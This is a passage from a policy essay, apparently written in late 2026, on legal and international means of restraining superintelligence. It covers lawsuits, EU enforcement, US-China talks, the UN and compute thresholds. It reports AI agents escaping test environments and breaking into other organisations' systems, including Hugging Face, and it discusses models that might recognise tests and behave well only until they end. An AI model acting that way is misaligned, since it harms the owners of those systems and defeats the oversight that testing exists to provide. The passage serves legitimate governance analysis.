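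California also has a lot of money to lose. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A governor might well hesitate to sign a law that could drive either company away.

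### The threat of federal preemption

Under the American constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which lawyers call preemption. A president cannot do this by order alone. In December 2025, Trump instead ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

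Butler may be right about the law, but this kind of pressure can weaken a state law before any judge rules. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the state replaced it in May with a weaker law based on giving people notice, before any court had decided the cases.

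Congress could override the states, but it has been reluctant to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state laws on developing AI models for three years, but not laws on deploying or using them. That is roughly the opposite of what people worried about superintelligence would want. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315). Critics thought this might mean eliminating those laws. In return, the draft would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year.

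Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Read literally, those areas don't include a state ban on training above some limit, so such a ban might survive, though developers would surely contest that.

In November Trahan published a summary of a revised version under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not yet released the full text. Much will depend on who decides which laws count as more protective. For example, if a state required a licence for training but gave developers longer to report incidents than the federal law did, a company could argue that the state law was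 weaker and therefore overridden.

The midterms made complete preemption less likely. Democrats gained six governorships and five attorney general's offices, including the one in Texas. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that states may move faster than Congress.

### What a court could order

On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving its agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes his two claims in detail. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models and allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation.

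The other claim is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim matters more for restraint because it concerns the danger itself, whereas a company could satisfy a rule against misleading people by disclosing that its testing was unsafe.

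NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major laboratory had identified. That is a fair description of the problem, and it shows a weakness of lawsuits, since an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors.

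The civil penalties are $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe $200,000. But a court could count more violations than incidents. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the company had distributed a very large number of misleading materials. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct, although profits from a test that goes wrong are hard to estimate.

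An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, could restrain OpenAI more than having to pay money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. So California wants safer development and has not asked for an end to it. The order could still work as a pause if the judge made OpenAI stop some activity until the safeguards were ready. A coalition of state attorneys general has already demanded a similar pause by letter, telling OpenAI to stop the testing that led to the breach "unless and until" it could show that such testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

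OpenAI could ignore the letter, but disobeying a judge's order would be contempt of court, which can lead to mounting fines and even jail for executives. The judge would need help to tell whether the company was complying, perhaps from a court-appointed expert monitor. A final judgment could also take years, during which OpenAI might train several generations of models. A preliminary injunction would be much quicker, but Bonta would have to persuade the judge that he was likely to win and that waiting for a trial would do more harm than the injunction.

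A few days earlier, on 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had asked for much more when they sued all five American frontier developers. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* adds that the order would also forbid work on AI that continuously improves itself without human oversight. If the groups won, a single state judge would impose restrictions that Congress has not enacted.

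The plaintiffs use the companies' own warnings against them. They quote Anthropic's statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously.

They will probably still lose. Since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show a loss of money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, though Bonta does not. The judge would also have to decide what makes one model "more capable" than another, and courts can decline to use this law to settle complex questions of economic policy. OpenAI made a related argument in a 2025 case brought by a Hawaii resident who wanted to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company could show that it had proper safety measures. Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing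 OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's answer that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. That argument is much stronger against a freeze on all American frontier AI development than it was against a suit about one product in one state.

### Paying afterwards or asking first

Most other cases against OpenAI concern harm that people say they have already suffered. Florida sued the company and Altman personally in June, with claims including negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* counts more than 30 suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The prospect of paying for harm is meant to make companies take more care beforehand, and it doesn't require anyone to define superintelligence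 or inspect a data centre.

Liability works badly when a company could cause more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than $1 trillion, so its expected liability is only $1 billion. If it cares only about money, it will spend up to $1 billion to remove the risk, even though removing it would be worth up to $100 billion. Compulsory insurance could close the gap if insurers sold enough of it, but Anthropic's filing gives reason to doubt that they would.

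Requiring permission beforehand avoids this problem and also reverses the burden of proof. Bonta must show in court that OpenAI's testing was unsafe, whereas a licensing agency would require OpenAI to show that it was safe. As long as nobody can reliably predict what a new model will do, whoever has the burden of proof will often lose, so the choice of system may decide more cases than the evidence does. Bonta's injunction would fall between the two systems, because he has to prove that past incidents broke the law, but if he does, the judge can set conditions on what OpenAI does next.

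### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator explicit power to take a general-purpose model off the market, which no American statute does. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The office can proceed in four steps.

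1. It requests information under Article 91 of the act. The office sent its first requests in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

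2. It evaluates the model under Article 92, if the answers are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including to source code. The unit responsible had 36 staff when the powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

3. It tells the provider what to do under Article 93. The Commission can require measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern, and it can have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

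4. It fines a provider that breaks the rules, refuses access or disobeys. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, where it exceeds 3%. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore lose 15% of it, while a large developer risks at most 3%, or about 11 days' revenue. If the fine were the only consequence, a developer that expected a six-week delay like Anthropic's to cost more than that would lose less by paying the fine.

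An order to withdraw a model is a heavier threat because the developer would lose its European sales for as long as the order lasted. The Commission has not yet used this power, and doing so would probably anger the White House. After Brussels fined Google €890 million in July under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years".

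The EU's AI Act is harder to apply to a model that never goes on sale. Suppose an American developer trains a model in Texas and uses it only in its own offices, to help build the next one. The act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, and this developer has not done so. The act also generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

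Its preamble is less clear. One passage excludes models used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Yet under the same passage, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A lawyer could therefore argue that the Texan model is covered. But a preamble can only help courts interpret a law, not extend it, so the model is probably outside the act.

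If the developer later sells the next model in Europe, that model is covered, and the AI Office could ask how it was built. By then, the developer will already have used the earlier model to help build it. The developer could also keep the next model out of Europe, where it would lose customers but could continue training.

The Commission has at least shown interest in what happens before release. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it sent formal requests to several companies after models escaped from their test environments. The Commission declined to answer journalists' questions about particular versions and whether they were available in the EU. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so the Commission may soon have to decide whether its powers cover such models.

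### Britain's testers

Britain has a respected testing body, the AI Security Institute, but it has no power to block anything. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how easily users can get around the models' safeguards. They often do this before release, as they and their American counterparts did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

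They can do this because developers let them. The institute said at its founding that it was not a regulator, and Parliament has not given it the power to demand a model or delay a launch. If its staff found a model alarming, they could tell the developer, warn ministers and publish their results, but the developer could still release the model. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, but the government has not yet passed them into law.

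Parliament has more leverage over AI development than most legislatures outside the United States and China, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British law could apply to its offices and researchers there. But Google could still train models on American computers with American staff, much as a Californian company could move a training run to Texas.

The European Commission has legal powers that Britain lacks, but few staff to use them. The AI Act allows it to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, so in principle it could bring in testers who have worked in Britain. The British institute might be reluctant to lend them, because developers now give it unreleased models voluntarily and would probably reconsider if its findings could lead to a European order to withdraw a model.

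## What can governments do together today?

The United States and China could together stop every frontier developer counted above. Congress could pass a law, and China's leaders could act with little or no new legislation. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to complete a security assessment before offering chatbots to the public, although the rule, like the EU's AI Act, does not cover models that a company keeps for its own use. If the two governments trusted each other, they could therefore restrain superintelligence without creating an international body, but so far they have only agreed to talk.

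### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in May 2024, under Biden, and then none for more than two years (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume them when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first round in the United States in September.

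When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two sides announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents, but they described these differently. The White House's fact sheet, carried in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), lists a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a channel for "SI incidents" and an agreement between the leaders to use the new term. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", and mentions no agreement about terms. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Negotiators would have to settle the wording before they could draft any agreement to restrain superintelligence.

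Neither the US nor China has promised to slow or stop any training, cap its models' capabilities, or let the other inspect a data centre. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and said China wanted the same. Xi said that the development of AI must always be "under human control", which is compatible with Trump's position as long as nobody specifies what control requires.

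The incident channel is meant to prevent misunderstandings. Suppose AI agents escape from a test in California and break into a hospital network in Shanghai. Chinese officials might mistake this for an American attack, and a prompt warning could keep them from retaliating. CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments that distrust each other could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents this way.

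But a government can only warn others about incidents it knows of, and American developers have no general duty to report theirs to the federal government. The other side also has to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither side has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

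On 10 November, Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be important later, because a shared limit on capability is of little use if the two countries measure capability differently.

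Bessent and He have their leaders' attention, but with them leading the talks on AI, a quarrel over tariffs or chips could hold those talks up. Both are also their countries' trade negotiators, and officials have prepared the new round within the trade consultations. In the earlier talks, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

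Such a quarrel was already under way when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The two governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

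Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This may be the most specific commitment from Shenzhen, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their published accounts. The new understanding covers much more, but outsiders have only Bessent's word for it. It also concerns only how armed forces use AI, so it would not restrict what a company trains.

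### China's proposed organisation

China's stated position is more favorable to international rules than America's. At the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, Chinese Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called the UN's new AI bodies "a significant step forward" (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). In Shenzhen, by contrast, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports.

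China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would coordinate rules and technical standards and help poorer countries develop and use AI. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and his government suggested putting the organisation's headquarters in the city. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

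None of this is a plan for restraint. China's proposal is mainly about spreading AI more widely, which many governments want far more than a limit on superintelligence. The organisation would also add little authority over frontier developers, because China can already give orders to its own companies and the United States is unlikely to submit American ones to a body based in Shanghai. If members adopted common safety standards for the AI they buy, they might have some influence on developers that wanted to sell to them, but those standards would not limit what developers could train.

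A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" between China and the United States unrealistic. She favours narrower work where the risks are clearly shared, such as technical exchanges on testing and joint simulations of an AI emergency. The September agreement fits this advice well, but restraint on superintelligence would require a much broader one.

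### Would restraint hand victory to China?

The usual American objection to a broader agreement is that China would win if the United States held back. Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reports that the treasury secretary made a version of this argument in June. The objection assumes that Chinese developers would continue while American ones waited, that they would take the lead before the Americans could resume, and that whatever they built would obey them or their government.

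China would probably continue development if the United States stopped alone, since its leaders have not offered to stop. The United States would probably keep its current lead through a halt of a few months, but not through one of several years.

The assumption that a superintelligence would obey its developers is the weakest. HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister in November that no reliable evidence shows present safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A government would gain nothing from a superintelligence that its developers could not control.

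Chinese scholars often argue that both countries face the same dangers. Tsinghua CISS, for example, thinks neither would benefit if small groups gained biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. Shared danger is a good reason to share warnings and safety tests, but a weak reason to hold back frontier development, because a government can fear terrorists using AI and still want the best AI for itself, perhaps partly to defend against them.

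A likely loss of control would be a much stronger reason to hold back, but a country that stopped alone would still be in danger from its rival's system. The risk of losing control is therefore mainly an argument for stopping together, which is compatible with Bessent's argument against stopping alone. The United States has some reason to slow down alone, because its developers are the most likely to reach the danger first. Slowing them would give everyone some time, but that time would run out if China did not join in.

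If both governments feared losing control more than losing the race, they would be in the second of the two games above, where each waits if it trusts the other to wait. Their statements do not clearly show that losing control worries them more. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA, and Xi talks about human control without saying how much progress he would give up for it.

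Export controls help preserve the American lead, and so the time in which American developers could slow down without being overtaken. But they also antagonise China, the government whose cooperation would matter most, and Asia Times describes a Chinese consensus that more curbs will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. If that is right, the United States should try to trade some of its controls for Chinese restraint while they still hold those companies back. Neither side has publicly proposed such a trade.

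### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 members have a vote, created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American objections. Their annual report summarises existing research and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe dangers without telling anyone to stop causing them. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others discuss the panel's findings and compare policies. Neither body may address military uses of AI.

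The panel might still be useful for a prohibition like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, which has no designated body to judge scientific consensus. The panel's forty experts come from every region and most do not work for AI companies, so they would be better placed than most to report whether scientists agreed. But governments would have to decide to attach legal consequences to the panel's findings, which have none at present.

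The Assembly could not impose the prohibition itself. The UN Charter lets it discuss almost any subject and make recommendations to members, but its decisions are binding only on internal matters such as the budget. Even if all 193 members voted to ban superintelligence, neither the United States nor OpenAI would have a legal duty to act on the vote. This is partly why resolutions on AI pass so easily. In March 2024, the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries, both without a vote.

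The UN General Assembly can also approve the text of a treaty, which binds the countries that ratify it. In 1996 India blocked a ban on nuclear tests at a disarmament conference in Geneva, so supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

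The Security Council has much stronger powers. Under the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. Once it finds a threat to international peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force. It has also made general rules, such as Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A similar resolution could require every state to license large training runs.

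The council could even enforce it. In 1991, after the Gulf War, it sent inspectors into Iraq to find and destroy the country's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. They found a great deal, despite years of Iraqi obstruction. But Iraq had just lost the war and had no veto on the council.

A council decision of this kind needs nine of fifteen votes and no vote against from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. The United States could therefore block a halt to frontier training even if the other fourteen members voted for it. China could protect Moonshot AI or DeepSeek in the same way, and Britain could protect Google DeepMind, which is based there. A country must abstain from some votes on disputes to which it is a party, but not from votes to order sanctions or authorise force. The countries likely to build a superintelligence could therefore veto action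 against themselves, although the council could bind a small country that tried to build one.

This limits what Altman and Amodei could achieve when they briefed the council on 23 September 2026. They could warn its members, but the only governments with direct power over their companies' headquarters did not need the council's permission to use it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for stronger international governance for years. At the council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, he welcomed the idea of a new UN body inspired by the agencies for atomic energy and civil aviation, among others. His term ends on 31 December 2026. The permanent members can veto candidates to succeed him, so a successor who wants to press Washington or Beijing on AI must first be acceptable to both.

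### The Manchester compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to make more progress through the G20, which is made up of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members account for 85% of the world economy, according to the UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*, and they include every country with a frontier developer. No member has a formal veto, but the G20 works by consensus and its agreements are political promises.

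Burnham told the UN in September that he would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for safe AI, as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026) reports. On 30 November he gave members of Parliament more detail. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards for what he calls a Manchester Compact:

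- People should remain in control of AI systems, able to identify problems and intervene.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI should benefit the public, for example in science and medicine.

Reporting and independent assessment would help governments find out about dangerous work. But the list does not include a limit on capabilities or a power to stop a company that exceeds one. "Able to intervene" could mean that an official is allowed to halt a training run, but it could equally mean that the developer has an off switch. The AI Security Institute is expected to propose technical standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and these may settle some of the details.

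Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. As he described it in ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), small working groups agreed on principles and each country then put them into practice. This precedent shows that a political promise can lead to binding rules if governments want them. In 2009 the G20's leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which has no legal power over any bank. Yet governments wrote much of what regulators agreed in the following years into national law, and large banks must now hold considerably more capital.

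In 2009 governments wanted international financial rules because banks had already failed and voters were angry. The US government now opposes international rules on AI, and Trump will be president until January 2029. The financial reforms were also slow. Regulators agreed on the main capital rules in 2010 and gave banks until 2019 to meet them in full. Leaders will not meet at Burnham's summit until 27 November 2027, almost a year after he told MPs that the world was near a tipping point. The most advanced AI could improve a lot in that time. According to HeadTopics, Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act.

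Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico, says that few people know what form the compact will take, and that Burnham will need American and Chinese approval. One senior figure familiar with the discussions suggested something closer to a coalition of the willing. Without the United States and China, such a coalition would have no direct authority over most frontier developers, but its members could still set conditions on sales in their own markets, as the EU does. If the Netherlands and South Korea joined, they could also threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines and memory chips that the leading developers' suppliers depend on. They would suffer serious consequences for using that threat against Washington, however, and nobody has publicly suggested that they should.

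### The network of safety institutes

Governments already cooperate on testing AI models. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among them. Staff from several institutes have since tested models together, partly to learn why different testers can get different results from the same model. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

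The new name is more accurate, because the network's members measure models and do not give permission to build them. Their methods could eventually provide a limit that different laboratories would measure in the same way, which Altman, Pachocki and Amodei have left out. If China joined, or if the bilateral dialogue adopted the same tests, the two sides might at least agree on which models were the most dangerous.

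Access to models is a more immediate problem. The British institute is probably the network's strongest member, yet Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from it in 2026 (*UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, The Business Times). Sharing methods among the ten institutes does not help if a developer can deny all of them access to its model.

### How the bodies compare

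The table shows how well each body meets the five requirements for an enforcer. "Partly" means the body has some of what is required, or would if its members carried out their stated plans.

| Body | Legal authority | Defined limit | Detection | Power to stop | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No, though each government has it at home | No | Partly, if each side reports its own incidents | No | No, as the talks are private |
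| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed) | No | No | No | No | Unclear until it has a charter |
| UN General Assembly, scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | No | No, as the panel reviews existing research | No | Partly, since every member state has a vote |
| UN Security Council | Yes, over states | No | Partly, as it can create inspectors but has none for AI | Yes, unless a permanent member objects | Weak, as no court routinely reviews its decisions |
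| Manchester compact (planned) | No | No | Partly, through incident reports and independent experts | No | Partly, through each national government |
| Network of safety institutes | No | No, though it could help to measure one | Partly, for models that developers share | No | Partly, through each national government |

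## Where would the limit be set, and how would a breach be found?

None of the international bodies described so far has a defined limit to enforce, and the word "superintelligence" does not supply one. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. A developer could therefore break a ban on superintelligence without knowing it, and the system would already exist by the time an inspector could prove the breach. For a similar reason, governments limit how much explosive people may store instead of just forbidding explosions. A ban on superintelligence likewise needs a limit on something that can be measured before the system is built.

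### Legal descriptions

Sanders and Casar's proposed bill would outlaw any system that fits either of its two descriptions of superintelligence. One covers AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", capabilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This is a much lower bar than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, because a system only has to match people, and only at a broad range of tasks.

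Whether present models already meet that description depends on which humans they have to match. Few adults can write working software, translate between dozens of languages and solve university physics problems, and the best models can do all three. They do less well than the leading specialists in each field. Claude, for example, still lags behind skilled people in choosing research goals, but that alone would not exempt it, because the description does not require a system to match people at everything.

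On a natural reading, the ban would probably cover the best models already on sale. The sponsors may not intend this, because they also want the new agency to remove dangerous capabilities from advanced models, which would make little sense if those models were all illegal. The full text may be narrower than the summary.

The other description covers AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or "undermining" the US government. This is closer to what people fear, but only a catastrophe would prove conclusively that an AI could do it. "Undermining" could also cover a model that merely writes effective propaganda. A defendant facing prison would argue that the law is too vague, and American courts can strike down a criminal law if people can't tell what it forbids.

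A legal description is still useful alongside a numerical limit. The agency can use it to understand the limit's purpose, and a court might be able to use it to punish a developer that built something plainly dangerous while staying under the limit.

### Tests of capability

A capability limit could forbid a model that can carry out a major cyberattack unaided, or one that can complete a given share of AI research tasks. Such limits are closely related to the danger, and the companies' own safety policies use them.

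Their main weakness is that a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it. The developer can test unfinished versions during training, but a dangerous ability might still appear between tests. After a model has passed, further training or software that lets it use tools can add new abilities.

A test also shows what a model did on one occasion, which may be less than it can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, his OpenAI essay of 22 November, Pachocki expects future models to become more aware of when people are testing them. A model that recognises a test could behave well until the test ends. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add that even if an inspector were sure that a model scored below the limit on a test of some danger, somebody would still have to show that models below the limit are safe.

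If two governments check each other's models, each also needs to know that the model it tests is the one the other side uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the tests in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, so neither side would see the other's secrets. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and they think the science of testing AI is still at an early stage.

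### Training compute

A limit on training compute can apply before a run starts, because the developer can work out the total from its plans:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the run achieves. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations (FLOP) per second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, the chips together perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second. They reach 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table gives the time for other numbers of chips and other limits, on the same assumptions.

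| Chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Biden's 2023 order required reports above 10^26. Both thresholds trigger duties but do not ban training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds four that set a figure above which training would be illegal. Those figures range from 10^24 to 10^27, a factor of a thousand.

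The proposed limits differ so much because nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A low limit would rule out many harmless models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a limit of 10^25 would have permitted it and one of 10^24 would not.

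Any fixed limit also weakens as researchers find better algorithms and data. Suppose training efficiency triples every year. After two years, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP to reach would take a ninth of that, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which 10,000 chips can supply in just over three days, or about 1,100 chips in 29 days. To keep that capability out of reach, a government would have to cut its limit by two-thirds every year. After five years the limit would be about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, and 41 chips could exceed it in about a month.

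Yet European regulators face pressure to raise their threshold. Frontier developers have roughly doubled their training compute every six months, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites researchers who recommend raising the EU's figure to 10^26. Raising the threshold makes sense for a rule meant to apply only to the most advanced models of the day, but a rule meant to stop anyone from building a particular capability has to lower its threshold over time, which will affect more and more developers.

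Developers can also improve a model without a large new training run, by fine-tuning an existing model, training a small model on a large one's output, or enlarging a finished model. They can also give a model more compute when it answers questions, for instance by letting it reason for longer or generate many answers and choose the best. Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training* that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once may need only 10^24 in a model given this extra compute. Neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's counted compute used to answer questions.

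*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models that have had the later training needed to benefit from more thinking time. This would close part of the gap, though regulators would have to examine that later training as well as the main run. The problem is also somewhat limited because many current techniques stop improving a model after a certain point, however much compute the developer adds.

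### Perplexity

OpenAI's proposed measure does not have the efficiency problem. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the whole text. Perplexity is e raised to that number, and lower scores on either mean better predictions. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half every time, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

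Pachocki published scores for several OpenAI models and named the abilities he associates with them. The perplexities in the table are correct only if he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

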